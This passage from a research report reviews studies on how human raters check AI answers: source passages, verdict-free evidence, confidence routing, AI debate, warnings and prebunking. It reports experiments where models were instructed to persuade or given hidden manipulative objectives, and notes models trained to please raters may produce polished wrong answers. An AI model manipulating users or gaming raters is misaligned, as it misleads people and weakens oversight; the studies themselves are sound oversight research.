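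The same paper reports a smaller experiment in which 192 people each questioned GPT-3.5 about four similar questions, without online research. The half who first read the model's arguments for both options answered 73% correctly, compared with 69% for the other half and 75% for the model alone. People who had read the arguments were more accurate than the rest when the model's initial answer was wrong, but not significantly more accurate overall. In 72 cases, people reached the right answer after the model's initial answer was wrong. The extended version reports that in 40 of those cases they had gotten the model to contradict itself, pieced the answer together from its replies, or both. In another 20, the model had changed its answer. Looking for contradictions won't help people catch errors when a model is consistently wrong.

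### The full text, passages or an explanation

Checking is much easier when the source is short and already open. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at Australia's national science agency, had 162 crowd workers check details, such as a study's location or main finding, that an AI system had supposedly extracted from three popular-science articles. On average, 30% of the details were wrong. One group could open the full article. Another saw the three paragraphs that shared the most distinctive words with the extracted detail. A third saw an AI-generated explanation that was meant to show why the detail was right but sometimes gave reasons it was wrong.

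The last two columns of the table follow from the reported accuracy and the share of details each group approved (71.5%, 64.7% and 86.5%).

| What raters saw | Time per correct verdict | Accuracy | Right details approved | Wrong details approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 seconds | 85.7% | 91% | 26% |
| Three passages | 33.0 seconds | 83.1% | 84% | 19% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 seconds | 80.8% | 98% | 60% |

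The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant, but accuracy is a poor measure here because someone who approved everything would have scored 70%. Discernment was about 65 points with the full article or the retrieved passages, and below 40 with the AI explanations. Irons and colleagues confirmed that people who saw explanations caught significantly fewer errors. Retrieved passages cut the time by 28% with no apparent loss of discernment, although raters became somewhat stricter.

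The passages may work less well for complex details. When a detail was a list or a summary, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than those with AI explanations. People with the full article also scored higher than those with passages, but that difference could be due to chance. Three paragraphs can easily leave out something that a summary should have covered.

The wrong details were also deliberate fabrications, and some were easy to refute, such as placing a Scottish study in Canada. The researchers discarded results from people who hadn't opened the supporting material, so the table covers only raters who complied. A developer would have to enforce the requirement, at least by logging whether raters open the source.

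### Approval and rejection should take equal effort

Requiring a source check changes how much work each verdict takes, and raters respond to that. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 crowd workers whether an AI system had read the right greenhouse-gas figure from a table in a company report. The researchers had written the AI's suggestions themselves. Half of the workers could reject a suggestion with one click, while the others also had to type the correct figure.

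When rejecting a suggestion required extra typing, people rejected fewer. They missed more errors but also wrongly rejected fewer correct figures. Overall accuracy was slightly higher with the extra typing, at 68% against 66%, but the difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for workers' characteristics and time spent. The small advantage may also depend on the particular test items. In one table, the suggestion was right but the rules were hard to apply, and only 21% of people judged it correctly, so anything that discouraged rejection would have improved accuracy on that item. A more consistent finding is that making one verdict more work leads people to choose the other more often.

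A simple model shows how large the push can be. Suppose a rater thinks an answer is right with probability p and would spend up to V minutes of effort to get a verdict right. If approving takes a minutes and rejecting takes r minutes, the rater does better by approving when

pV − a > (1 − p)V − r,

which is the same as

p > 1/2 + (a − r)/(2V).

If V is five minutes and rejecting takes one minute longer than approving, the threshold falls from 50% to 40%, and the rater approves some answers that are probably wrong. If the rater instead has to spend two minutes copying out a supporting passage to approve but can reject with a click, the threshold rises to 70%, and the rater rejects some answers that are probably right. In both cases the rater's strictness changes, but the ability to tell right from wrong answers does not. The threshold stays at 50% for every rater, however much each cares about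 accuracy, only if approving and rejecting take the same time (a = r).

Approval and rejection should therefore take the same effort. A rule that raters must check the source "before approving" makes rejection easier. Whichever way they decide, raters should copy the most relevant passage and mark whether it supports the claim, contradicts it or doesn't settle the matter. Beck and colleagues recommend having different people make any corrections the developer wants.

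Even with identical forms, finding a passage takes less effort than establishing that it isn't there. If a source takes ten minutes to read and the passage could be anywhere in it, finding the passage takes five minutes on average, while ruling it out takes all ten. A time limit with a separate "not found" verdict reduces this difference and keeps raters from recording a failed search as an approval. That verdict would have suited many of Recchia and colleagues' participants.

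Equal effort doesn't make anyone check. Checking is worthwhile for a rater only if the gain in accuracy, multiplied by V, exceeds the time it takes. In Irons and colleagues' study, reading the article took 46 seconds and raised accuracy to about 86%, from the 70% a rater would get by approving everything, so it was worthwhile for anyone with a V above about five minutes. If the AI were right 95% of the time and the same check raised accuracy to 98%, V would have to exceed 25 minutes. Raters therefore have less reason to check as models improve.

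The evidence that bonuses raise V is discouraging. Beck and colleagues offered a bonus to the most accurate 10% of workers, and it had no significant effect on accuracy. Workers caught 82% of misspelt or invented figures and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong cell, but only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules, and a bonus can't give workers that understanding.

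### What a check costs

The table shows how checking time would affect the cost of rating 10,000 answers once each, at the $15 an hour used in earlier examples.

| Time per check | Ratings per hour | Rater hours for 10,000 answers | Cost of 10,000 ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 30 | 333 | $5,000 |
| 5 minutes | 12 | 833 | $12,500 |
| 20 minutes | 3 | 3,333 | $50,000 |

Two minutes is a realistic estimate for checking a short answer when the source is already open. Rashkin and colleagues' annotators averaged 137 seconds per chatbot reply when they started and 73 seconds once they had experience. News summaries took them 308 seconds at first and 264 later, so five minutes is a fair estimate for those. Writing out reasons adds time. In the pilot, where annotators had to justify every verdict, a chatbot reply took more than six minutes, though inexperience must account for some of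 that.

The 20-minute check in Recchia and colleagues' study cost more than the table suggests, because they paid $17.50 per question. At that rate, 10,000 ratings would cost $175,000. Yet participants were about as accurate as someone who approved every answer without reading it. Specialists might do better, but there is little evidence for this. Participants who reported some legal or medical experience did not do significantly better than the rest, so a developer would probably need real experts, who would charge more per hour.

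For most answers, a developer can reduce the time raters spend checking sources by requiring the answering model to cite a specific passage instead of a whole document, and by having raters check only the claims that answer the user's question. An assistant could also gather the evidence for the rater, but its choice of evidence could sway the verdict.

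## Showing raters evidence but no verdict

An AI assistant can do most of the searching for a source check. It finds web pages that bear on a claim and copies out the relevant passages, and the rater reads them and judges the claim. Such assistants usually reach a verdict too and can explain it, so developers have to choose whether to show raters the verdict and explanation as well. A fluent explanation may sway raters just as a fluent answer does.

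In the Google DeepMind study *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this by showing different groups of raters different parts of one assistant's output.

### Taking the assistant's output apart

The researchers collected 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three people trained in fact-checking judged each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and their majority verdict became the gold label. The raters in the experiments were online workers screened for general competence, not for skill at fact-checking. They could search the web themselves whether or not they had the assistant.

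The assistant was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro fine-tuned on human demonstrations of fact-checking. It split a sentence into claims, searched the web and selected quotes. It then explained whether each claim was accurate and gave a verdict on each claim and on the whole sentence. A program checked that every quote appeared word for word in the search results.

The researchers ran the assistant 50 times on each sentence and discarded badly formatted outputs, which left an average of about 33. They took the most common verdict as the assistant's verdict and the share of outputs with that verdict as its confidence. For example, if 20 of 33 outputs have the verdict "accurate", the assistant's verdict is "accurate" with 61% confidence.

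The paper's sample output, about a sentence on strawberries and vitamin C, shows how a verdict can obscure conflicting evidence. One quote gives an adult's daily need as 40 mg of vitamin C, and another gives the content of raw strawberries as 58.8 mg per 100 g. A third gives a general range of 5 to 50 mg per 100 g for fresh strawberries. The assistant's verdict, "accurate" with 95% confidence, is based on the 58.8 mg figure and doesn't account for the range. A rater who sees only the quotes has to reconcile them, and may notice that at the low end 100 g would supply only an eighth of an adult's daily need.

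In the first wave, unassisted raters judged all 1,918 sentences. The researchers then had ten separate groups judge the 611 sentences where the assistant's confidence was 75% or less. One group had no assistance, one saw only search results, and one saw search results and the selected quotes. Six more saw various combinations of quotes, reasoning, verdicts and confidence. The last saw two outputs that argued for opposite verdicts.

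### Results on the 280 most doubtful sentences

The main analysis covers the 280 sentences where the assistant's confidence was 62% or less. Its verdict was right on 60.5% of them. Unassisted raters were right 67.3% of the time. (A caption in the paper gives 69.3%, but 67.3% is the figure in the text and the one that fits the breakdown below.)

Raters who saw search results and selected quotes reached 73.3% accuracy and were the only group significantly more accurate than the unassisted raters. Those who saw search results without the quotes reached 68.7%. The quotes therefore probably accounted for most of the improvement, although the difference between those two groups could be due to chance.

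| What raters saw | Accuracy, all 280 sentences | Assistant's verdict right | Assistant's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotes | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Quotes, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The 45% in the last row follows from the other two figures in that row. Raters who saw everything except the confidence score did very well when the assistant was right, but they relied on it far too much when it was wrong, scoring about 16 points below raters with no help. Raters who also saw the confidence score showed a similar pattern, with 84% accuracy when the assistant was right and significant over-reliance when it was wrong. A verdict with a confidence score but no reasoning also caused significant over-reliance, while a verdict alone did not.

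Raters learned in the tutorial that the assistant made mistakes and that they should be critical of it. They also saw a notice above its output that the information could be misleading, and a "could be incorrect" label on each verdict. These warnings were not enough to prevent over-reliance. Every assisted group saw such warnings, so the study can't show whether over-reliance would have been worse without them.

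Quotes alone helped when the assistant was right (79.3% against 71.3%) and did no measurable harm when it was wrong (64.0% against 61.5%). Jain and colleagues suggest that the quotes may have been useful even when the verdict was wrong, because the assistant's mistake may have come after it selected them, in its reasoning. Quotes can still mislead if the assistant leaves out a page that contradicts the claim.

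The benefit of quotes is less certain than the harm from verdicts. The comparison between quotes and no assistance has a p-value of 0.023, which would not be significant after a standard correction for the nine comparisons with the unassisted group. The p-value for over-reliance on reasoning and verdicts is below 0.001. The study also didn't vary the tone of Gemini's sentences, so it measures how well raters check facts but doesn't directly measure how well they resist the influence of polished writing.

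### Do raters read the evidence?

Quotes help only if raters read them. In Kim, Vaughan and colleagues' experiment on clickable sources, people opened a source 22% to 28% of the time. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, cite that figure as a reason to put the evidence inside the interface. They had 208 crowd workers consider eight fact-checking claims each, shown with an AI verdict, a certainty score and two evidence documents that opened with a click. Some participants also saw an explanation of the verdict or of the system's uncertainty.

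Participants named the evidence as the most useful information whether or not the AI was right, but they used it less when they also had an explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis that includes the experiment, reports that explanations didn't increase over-reliance, and that participants often used the evidence to spot persuasive but misleading explanations. However, every participant saw the verdict, so the experiment didn't test the effect of hiding it.

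In a pilot for the same study, Warren and colleagues asked people whether a claim was true, with no time limit. People often read the evidence and ignored the AI's verdict and explanation. The researchers wanted to study reactions to the AI, so they changed the question to whether to use its prediction or do more research, and set a five-minute limit. The original question is probably better for a developer who wants independent verdicts, but the researchers made the change after only three pilot sessions, so this is an observation rather than a result.

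### When a verdict would help more

Whether showing the verdict pays off depends on how often it is right. Let q be the share of sentences on which the assistant is right, g the accuracy that raters gain on those sentences and h the accuracy they lose on the others. The display then changes overall accuracy by

qg − (1 − q)h.

When raters saw quotes, reasoning and verdicts, they did about 15 points better when the assistant was right (g) and about 16 points worse when it was wrong (h). The assistant was right 60.5% of the time (q = 0.605), so the overall gain was only about 2 points. When raters saw only quotes, they did 8 points better when the assistant was right and 2.5 points better when it was wrong (h = −2.5), so the overall gain was about 6 points.

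If g and h stayed the same on other sentences, adding reasoning and verdicts would beat quotes alone when the assistant was right more than about 74% of the time. Consistent with this, some other displays in the study did better than quotes on sentences where the assistant was more confident. But on those sentences the assistant's verdict was more accurate than any group of raters, so a developer who wanted only the most accurate label would have little reason to ask a person.

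### Sending only doubtful sentences to people

This suggests a division of labour that the researchers call confidence-based hybridization. The developer accepts the assistant's verdict on any sentence where its confidence is above a threshold and sends the rest to people.

Over all 1,918 sentences, the assistant was right 87.7% of the time. In the first wave, individual unassisted raters were right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote of about five of them was right 80.6% of the time. But on the 280 doubtful sentences, the majority vote was right more often than the assistant, 71.3% to 60.5%. Using the vote for those sentences and the assistant for the other 1,638 gave an overall accuracy of 89.3%.

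The arithmetic shows how much better raters can improve the total. The assistant must have been right on about 92.4% of the other 1,638 sentences, so if people are right on a share a of the 280, overall accuracy is

(1,638 × 0.924 + 280 × a) / 1,918.

Each additional ten points of accuracy on the doubtful sentences adds about 1.5 points overall.

When the people who rated the doubtful sentences also saw search results and quotes, overall accuracy reached 91.3%. If the threshold was still 62%, their majority vote was right on about 85% of the 280 sentences, about 14 points better than the first wave's unassisted vote. Quotes had raised individual accuracy by only 6 points, so they probably don't explain all the improvement. To collect enough ratings, Jain and colleagues opened this experiment to everyone who had taken part before, and they acknowledge that practice could have contributed.

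The choice of threshold may also have inflated the result. The researchers chose 62% because it was among the values that gave the highest accuracy on these same sentences, and they had no separate set to test it on. Any threshold in a range below 74% did better than the assistant alone, so the gain doesn't depend on using exactly 62%, but it could be smaller on new sentences.

Routing also misses errors when the assistant is fairly confident. The assistant was wrong on about 236 of the 1,918 sentences, and only about 111 of those were among the 280 that went to people. No rater would have seen the other 125 or so. A developer could estimate how many errors remain by having people check a random sample of the confident verdicts.

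### Quotes stopped helping as raters improved

In a third wave of experiments, unassisted raters were right on 82.7% of the full set, up from 75.1% in the first wave. The researchers attribute the rise at least partly to practice. On the 280 doubtful sentences, unassisted raters were right 74.1% of the time, slightly more often than raters with quotes in the second wave.

Quotes no longer made a significant difference, and showing everything, including verdicts and confidence, lowered accuracy from 74.1% to 70.0%. This can happen because, by the formula above, better raters gain less from a correct verdict and lose more from a wrong one. A display that pulls raters towards the assistant's opinion therefore becomes less useful as they improve, even if the assistant hasn't changed.

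| Who judged the 280 doubtful sentences (third wave, majority vote) | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences |
|---|---|
| Unassisted raters | 90.3% |
| Raters with search results and quotes | 90.5% |
| Raters with quotes, reasoning and verdicts | 89.3% |
| The same, with confidence | 88.9% |

Every arrangement still beat the assistant's own 87.7%. Routing therefore kept its advantage when the raters' skill changed, but quotes did not. But both tests used the same sentences and the same assistant. A more accurate assistant might leave fewer sentences, or none, on which people do better than it does.

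Paying for accuracy didn't produce the same improvement. In a separate test, raters could double their hourly pay by completing at least six ratings and getting 80% of them right. Unassisted accuracy was 68.9% with the bonus and 67.3% without it, while accuracy with quotes was 72.4% with the bonus and 73.3% without it. Neither difference was significant. With the bonus, the advantage of quotes over no assistance shrank to 3.5 points and could have been due to chance.

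It is still unclear whether people can keep contributing as AI judges improve. *Human-AI Complementarity for Alignment* (Sampura Research, 2026) argues that most research on supervising AI uses language models in place of human judges because they are cheaper and quicker to test. Sampura is a nonprofit founded to study the combination of human and AI judgment with real people.

### Time per rating

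Raters completed 25.2 ratings an hour in the first wave and 14.2 in the second, or about 2.4 and 4.2 minutes per rating. At $15 an hour, a rating would cost 60 cents in the first wave and $1.06 in the second. This difference doesn't isolate the assistant's effect, because the waves differed in other ways. The first covered every sentence, most of which were easy for the assistant. The second covered only the 611 on which it was less confident, and these probably take people longer to check too. The waves also ran at different times, and raters in the second could return for more sessions without repeating the tutorial.

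The first-wave rate of 25.2 ratings an hour is also hard to reconcile with the study's totals. The 1,918 sentences received an average of 5.32 ratings each, or about 10,200 in total. The researchers recruited for 800 hours, which would mean fewer than 13 ratings an hour. The higher rate fits only if people worked about half of those hours, or if it excludes time spent on things like the tutorial.

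A clean comparison would use raters with and without quotes on the same sentences in the same wave. The appendix charts the average time per rating for each group but gives no exact figures. Quotes might still save time overall by reducing the number of raters needed. On the 280 doubtful sentences, one rater with quotes was right 73.3% of the time, and a vote of about five raters without quotes was right 71.3% of the time. The vote came from the earlier wave, so the comparison is rough. Even if quotes doubled the time per rating, one rater with quotes would take less than half the time of five without. The developer would also have to pay for 50 runs of the assistant per sentence, though fewer would be enough if nobody needed a precise confidence score.

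### Two opposing arguments

Debate shows the rater two opposing verdicts rather than withholding them. One AI system argues for each side, and the rater decides which is right. If each system exposes the other's mistakes, the rater may be able to judge claims they would struggle to check alone.

In the DeepMind study's debate condition, raters saw one full output arguing the sentence was accurate and another arguing it was inaccurate. Their accuracy was 64.9%, compared with 67.3% for unassisted raters and 73.3% for those shown quotes. Only the gap between debate and quotes was statistically significant. Raters showed no sign of over-reliance, but debate also didn't help them when the assistant's usual verdict was right. Jain and colleagues suspect that many raters ignored the arguments, which were twice as long as any other display. The assistant also hadn't been trained to argue both sides.

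Debate worked better in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025). Participants judged claims about COVID-19 and stated their confidence. They then either followed a debate between two copies of GPT-4o or talked to a single copy, the consultant, which argued for a randomly assigned side. Both formats had three rounds, and participants could ask questions. Afterwards they judged each claim again.

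| Format | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Consultant, all sessions | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Consultant arguing for the right side | 62% | 84% |
| Consultant arguing for the wrong side | 61% | 37% |

The last two rows combine the study's separate figures for consultants who agreed and disagreed with the judge. The pattern is the same as when DeepMind's raters saw reasoning and verdicts, but stronger, and the gains and losses nearly cancel out. Only 49% of judges who started with the right answer kept it when the consultant argued against it. Hearing a fluent case for only one side moves people towards that side, whether or not that side is right.

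Several differences could explain why debate helped in one study and not in the other. One is that Rahman and colleagues gave their debaters sources that the judges couldn't open, so the arguments contained information the judges lacked, while DeepMind's raters could search the web. Earlier experiments fit this explanation. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews past work and reports that debate has beaten a single adviser when the debaters had a text hidden from the judge, but without that advantage it has not consistently beaten letting judges answer directly.

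The COVID-19 debates were also interactive, and each took about 11 minutes, so a judge could make between five and six judgements an hour, well under half the rate on DeepMind's harder sentences. The researchers picked the 51 debate judges from the 68 people who had already done the consultancy sessions, choosing those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges therefore weren't equivalent to the consultancy judges, and they had more practice. Their accuracy before the debates was only 2 points higher than in the consultancy sessions, which suggests that they knew little more about the claims, but they may have been better at weighing arguments.

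Carro and colleagues avoided the practice problem by having each person judge only one debate. The topics were little-known scientific and technical developments, and about half the judges were chosen because they started with a false belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, while a single adviser made no significant difference (51.3% before and 48.8% after). The improvement after debate is significant, but the starting accuracy was below the 50% expected from guessing on a two-choice question. The percentages match a group of 92 judges, and with that many judges, 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing. Some of the gain could therefore come from judges who came to doubt their first answer and then chose almost at random.

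For checking facts that are available online, the evidence favors quotes without a verdict over debate. The only study to test both methods on the same sentences found that raters were significantly more accurate with quotes. Debate has a stronger case when raters can't open the sources themselves. Even then, having a program check quotes word for word, as in DeepMind's assistant, would at least stop the debaters from inventing what a source says.

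## Warning raters about persuasive wrong answers

Developers can also tell raters what to watch out for, without changing the answers, the form or the evidence. A warning describes a risk, such as answers that sound authoritative but are wrong. Prebunking adds a weak example of the tactic and an explanation of how to see through it. For example, developers might show raters the sentence "Experts agree that bats are completely blind, which is why they navigate by sound" and explain that it names no expert, that its certainty is not evidence, and that bats can see.

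Prebunking comes from inoculation theory, which the psychologist William McGuire published in 1964. The theory holds that weakened arguments against an attitude prepare people to resist stronger ones later, much as a vaccine prepares the immune system (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023, *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*). *Inoculating Against Fake News About COVID-19* divides the treatment into a forewarning of the attack and a refutation in advance, so a warning alone is only one of the two parts. McGuire's theory was about protecting attitudes that people already hold, but a rater often has no opinion about a new question. Later researchers therefore teach people to recognize common misleading techniques, hoping that this protects them on new topics.

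### A 57-word warning about persuasion

In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a warning on 3,208 Americans. The warning said that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may present only one side of an issue. The September 2026 paper has not yet been peer reviewed.

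In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the second, 1,216 people each discussed one of 15 political questions, such as the death penalty for murder, with Grok 4.5. The researchers instructed both models to change people's minds and measured attitudes before and after each conversation. Across the two experiments, warnings cut attitude change by 48.1% (95% confidence interval 36.8% to 59.5%).

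The effect looks smaller in points. On a 100-point scale, attitudes moved by an average of 8.42 points without a warning, and warnings reduced that movement by 2.06 points, which is about a quarter rather than a half. The two figures don't contradict each other, because the averages weight the topics differently.

Some people in the second experiment also learned which way the model would argue, but this had no detectable further effect. The general warning reduced attitude change by 3.23 points and the more specific one by 3.50 (p = 0.86 for the difference). This is useful for rating because developers can give a general warning without knowing which answers are wrong.

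However, the experiments measured political attitudes on issues with reasonable arguments on both sides, not judgments of correctness. Every model was also trying to persuade, so there was no honest adviser that people should have believed. Someone who ignored everything the model wrote would count as a success. General trust in AI fell by only 0.8 points, which could be chance. This suggests that people did not become suspicious of AI in general, but someone who still trusts AI in general can reject a right answer.

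### Stricter raters and better raters

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham cite a 2020 experiment by Clayton and colleagues in which a general warning about misleading information on social media lowered belief in true headlines as well as false ones.

Signal detection theory separates strictness from discernment. It assumes that each answer gives the rater an impression of how true it is, and that the rater approves any answer whose impression passes a threshold. A stricter rater has a higher threshold. A more discerning rater gets impressions from right and wrong answers that overlap less. The standard measure of discernment, d′, is the distance between the average impressions of right and wrong answers, in standard deviations:

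d′ = z(share of right answers approved) − z(share of wrong answers approved)

Here z(p) is the point on a standard normal curve with a fraction p of the area below it. The formula assumes that both sets of impressions follow normal curves of equal width.

Suppose raters approve 80% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, which gives a d′ of 0.84 − 0 = 0.84. After a warning they approve 65% and 35%, and d′ is 0.385 − (−0.385) = 0.77. The false positive rate has fallen by 15 points because the raters have become stricter, without getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The gap between the two approval rates is 30 points both times, but d′ falls slightly. To keep d′ at 0.84 with a false positive rate of 35%, raters would have to approve about 68% of right answers.

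This strictness hurts raters' overall accuracy more as models improve. If half of a model's answers are right, accuracy is 65% with or without the warning. If 90% are right, the warning lowers accuracy from 77% to 65%, because raters reject many more right answers.

### Warnings tested on right and wrong answers

In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) ran the experiment most like a rating task. They had GPT-3.5 write a correct answer to each of 54 general-knowledge questions, then a version with minor fabrications and another with major ones. For a question about Napoleon's height, the correct answer was about 5 feet 6 inches, the minor fabrication 5 feet 4 and the major one 7 feet 2. Each of 419 crowd workers scored 18 answers for accuracy from 1 to 5. For about half of the workers, every answer came with a warning that it might contain inaccurate information.

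*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested a one-sentence reminder to verify the AI's advice and adapt it to the problem. About 400 crowd workers, divided among four versions of the advice, answered two difficult questions from the US law school admission test and estimated how many beans were in two jars. They answered first on their own, then again after seeing advice from GPT-4o that was often wrong by design.

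In the table, a score of 4 or 5 counts as accepting an answer in Nahar and colleagues' study. For the law school questions, accepting means switching to the AI's answer, and for the jars it means moving more than halfway towards the AI's estimate. Advice about a jar counts as "right" if it would have improved the person's own estimate. The values of d′ are calculated from the group averages.

| Task | Right answers accepted, without → with warning | Wrong answers accepted, without → with warning | d′, without → with warning |
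|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, minor fabrications | 72% → 72% | 50% → 46% | 0.59 → 0.69 |
| General knowledge, major fabrications | 72% → 72% | 27% → 23% | 1.20 → 1.33 |
| Law school questions | 66% → 71% | 56% → 44% | 0.26 → 0.70 |
| Beans in a jar | 80% → 74% | 61% → 53% | 0.56 → 0.57 |

Nahar and colleagues' warning helped people tell fabricated answers from correct ones. It significantly lowered the accuracy scores people gave to both kinds of fabricated answer and had no detectable effect on the scores of correct ones. But the improvement was small, and people who saw the warning still accepted nearly half of the answers with minor fabrications. The instructions to GPT-3.5 suggested adding "an exciting twist", which may have given suspicious readers a clue. A wrong answer from a model trained to please raters may not contain one.

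Participants could also click "like" or "dislike" on each answer, as ChatGPT users can. The warning raised the share of disliked answers from 26.6% to 30.8% but had no significant effect on likes. A developer who trained only on likes would therefore have gained little from the warning.

The reminder had the largest effect on the law school questions, but there were only two of them, and the final accuracy of people who saw the reminder did not differ significantly from that of people who didn't. With the jars, people who saw the reminder moved less towards both good and bad advice, so it seems only to have made them stricter, although neither change was statistically significant.

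*Enhancing Critical Thinking with AI* (2025) reports a more favourable result. When an AI's answers contained serious fabrications, people who saw a standard warning answered 69% of questions correctly, compared with 56% for people who saw no warning. When the answers contained no serious fabrications, the figures were 97% with the standard warning and 100% without a warning. People who saw warnings tailored to the answer did best. The reported significance test covers all three groups together, so it doesn't establish that the standard warning worked by itself.

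In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) conclude that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the interventions they review. In one study they cite, the notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. Descriptions of where a particular AI system tends to fail worked better, helping people catch its errors in three kinds of task. This favours telling raters "this model often invents dates" rather than "this model can be wrong", provided the developer has measured which mistakes the model makes.

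Raters of AI answers may also have more room to become stricter than news readers do. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, pooled 67 articles with 194,438 participants and found that people were better at rating false news as false than true news as true. Nahar and colleagues' unwarned participants showed the opposite pattern, recognizing 72% of correct answers as correct but only 25% of minor fabrications and 48% of major ones as wrong.

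### Whether prebunking does better

Researchers have disputed whether prebunking makes people more discerning or only stricter. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed five studies of *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*, two online games that teach players how misinformation works. When the true and false news items were comparable, players became no better at telling them apart, but they rated more of both as false.

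A larger reanalysis, *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025), contradicts this. Across 33 experiments with 37,025 participants, both games and videos improved discernment without making people more sceptical overall. Sander van der Linden, a co-author, is a leading advocate of prebunking, but *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* supports the same conclusion. It combined 42 studies and found that prebunking made false items less credible (by 0.36 standard deviations) and real items more credible (by 0.20). If prebunking only made people stricter, real items would have become less credible too.

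On balance, the evidence now suggests that this training modestly improves discernment, at least for news. The benefit may not carry over to raters, because much of the training teaches people to recognize manipulative techniques, and a wrong answer about a chemical formula may not use any. The benefit can be narrow even within one subject. In exploratory analyses, *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* found that people who had received an inoculation about accuracy were better at recognizing false statements against climate action, but not false statements in favour of it or true statements of either kind.

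### Why a comparison may not change

Suppose a rater thinks a polished wrong answer is worth 6 out of 7 and a plain right answer is worth 5. If a warning leads the rater to take one point off each, the scores become 5 and 4, and the wrong answer still scores higher. The Bradley–Terry probability stays the same because the gap between the scores hasn't changed.

The warning changes the rater's choice only if it lowers the polished answer's score by over a point more than the plain answer's. It could do this by getting the rater to discount an answer's confidence in particular, or to look up the fact on which the answers disagree. A general reminder that AI makes mistakes applies equally to both answers. A warning such as "The more confident answer is not more likely to be right" at least addresses the difference between them, though none of these experiments tested that wording.

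Signal detection theory also roughly predicts how a warning would affect comparisons between two answers. If the rater picks whichever answer seems more likely to be true, and the impressions of the two answers vary independently, the chance of picking the right answer over the wrong one is Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the reverse of z and converts a point on the normal curve back into a share. The predicted chance falls from 72% to 71% for the stricter raters in the earlier example, and rises from 66% to 69% for Nahar and colleagues' minor fabrications.

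Absolute scoring doesn't solve the problem. If a warning lowers raters' approval of every answer by 15 points, a reward model trained on their approvals learns to score every answer lower, but the gap between right and wrong answers doesn't change. Training the answering model on those scores then rewards correctness no more than it would have without the warning.

### Labelling manipulative tactics

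A warning can also appear beside the wording it refers to, as in DISARM, a chat interface that Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) built for *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*. After the AI's third reply, a notice tells the user that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a tag under each manipulative reply labels the pressure it applies as emotional, cognitive or social. If the user opens the reply, the interface highlights the phrase, names the tactic, such as flattery or an appeal to authority, and describes the hidden motive it may serve.

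The researchers tested DISARM with 488 people who asked for advice from an AI agent with a harmful hidden objective, such as pushing someone who asked about managing money towards risky decisions. People's beliefs moved 15.3 points towards the agent's objective on a 100-point scale without the interface and 3.3 points with it, a 78% reduction. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the tags from that of the opening notice, which is itself a warning.

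DISARM would be hard to use for rating because its interface labelled each reply with the tactic the agent had chosen before writing it. Ordinary answers come with no such plan, so a person or a classifier has to infer the tactics from the text. When two of the researchers independently labelled 100 replies, their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.35 to 0.49. An AI classifier's agreement with them was 0.01 to 0.11, barely better than chance.

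The experiment also had no honest agent, so it can't show whether the labels helped people tell good advice from bad. People who saw the labels rated the agent as less ethical, less reliable and less capable, and its advice as less accurate and less helpful, which was reasonable for this agent. But a right answer can also open with flattery or cite an authority, and a rater who saw the same labels on it might mark it down too, so the labels could bias raters against polished answers.

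### Repeated warnings and the time they take

Habituation means that people respond less to a warning the more often they see it. Smith and colleagues cite 2016 research by Anderson and colleagues on how the brain habituates to computer security warnings. In Smith and colleagues' preliminary interviews, some people thought that repeated notices could become a burden, so the final version of DISARM interrupts the user only once. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* also cautions that a fixed disclaimer may stop working in long-term use. Neither that paper nor the DISARM study measured this decline.

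A rater who grades 20 answers an hour would see a warning attached to every answer 160 times in an eight-hour day, while Nahar and colleagues' participants saw theirs 18 times. The gains they measured may therefore apply only to the first hour of work. A developer can check by mixing answers with gold labels into the whole shift and comparing d′ at the start and the end. If d′ falls, the developer could vary where the warning appears, or show it only when errors are especially likely, as *To Rely or Not to Rely?* suggests.

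Reading a warning takes very little time. At 240 words a minute, Orchinik and Rand's 57 words take about 14 seconds, which costs 6 cents at $15 an hour, a negligible amount if raters see the warning once a day. Nahar and colleagues' 11-word line would take about three seconds per answer if raters read it every time, reducing throughput from 20 ratings an hour to 19.7. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, people who saw the reminder spent about as long on the advice as people who did not. A warning that prompts raters to look things up will take much longer, and raters with a three-minute limit may only have time to respond by rejecting more answers.

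## Training raters with examples and feedback

Raters who only read a warning must work out for themselves which answers it applies to. In training, they practise on answers whose correctness the trainer knows, then learn which ones they misjudged. Training takes longer than reading a warning, but a rater may complete thousands of ratings afterwards. Most of the research on rater training comes from job appraisal, where managers score employees, and medical education, where examiners score students' clinical skills.

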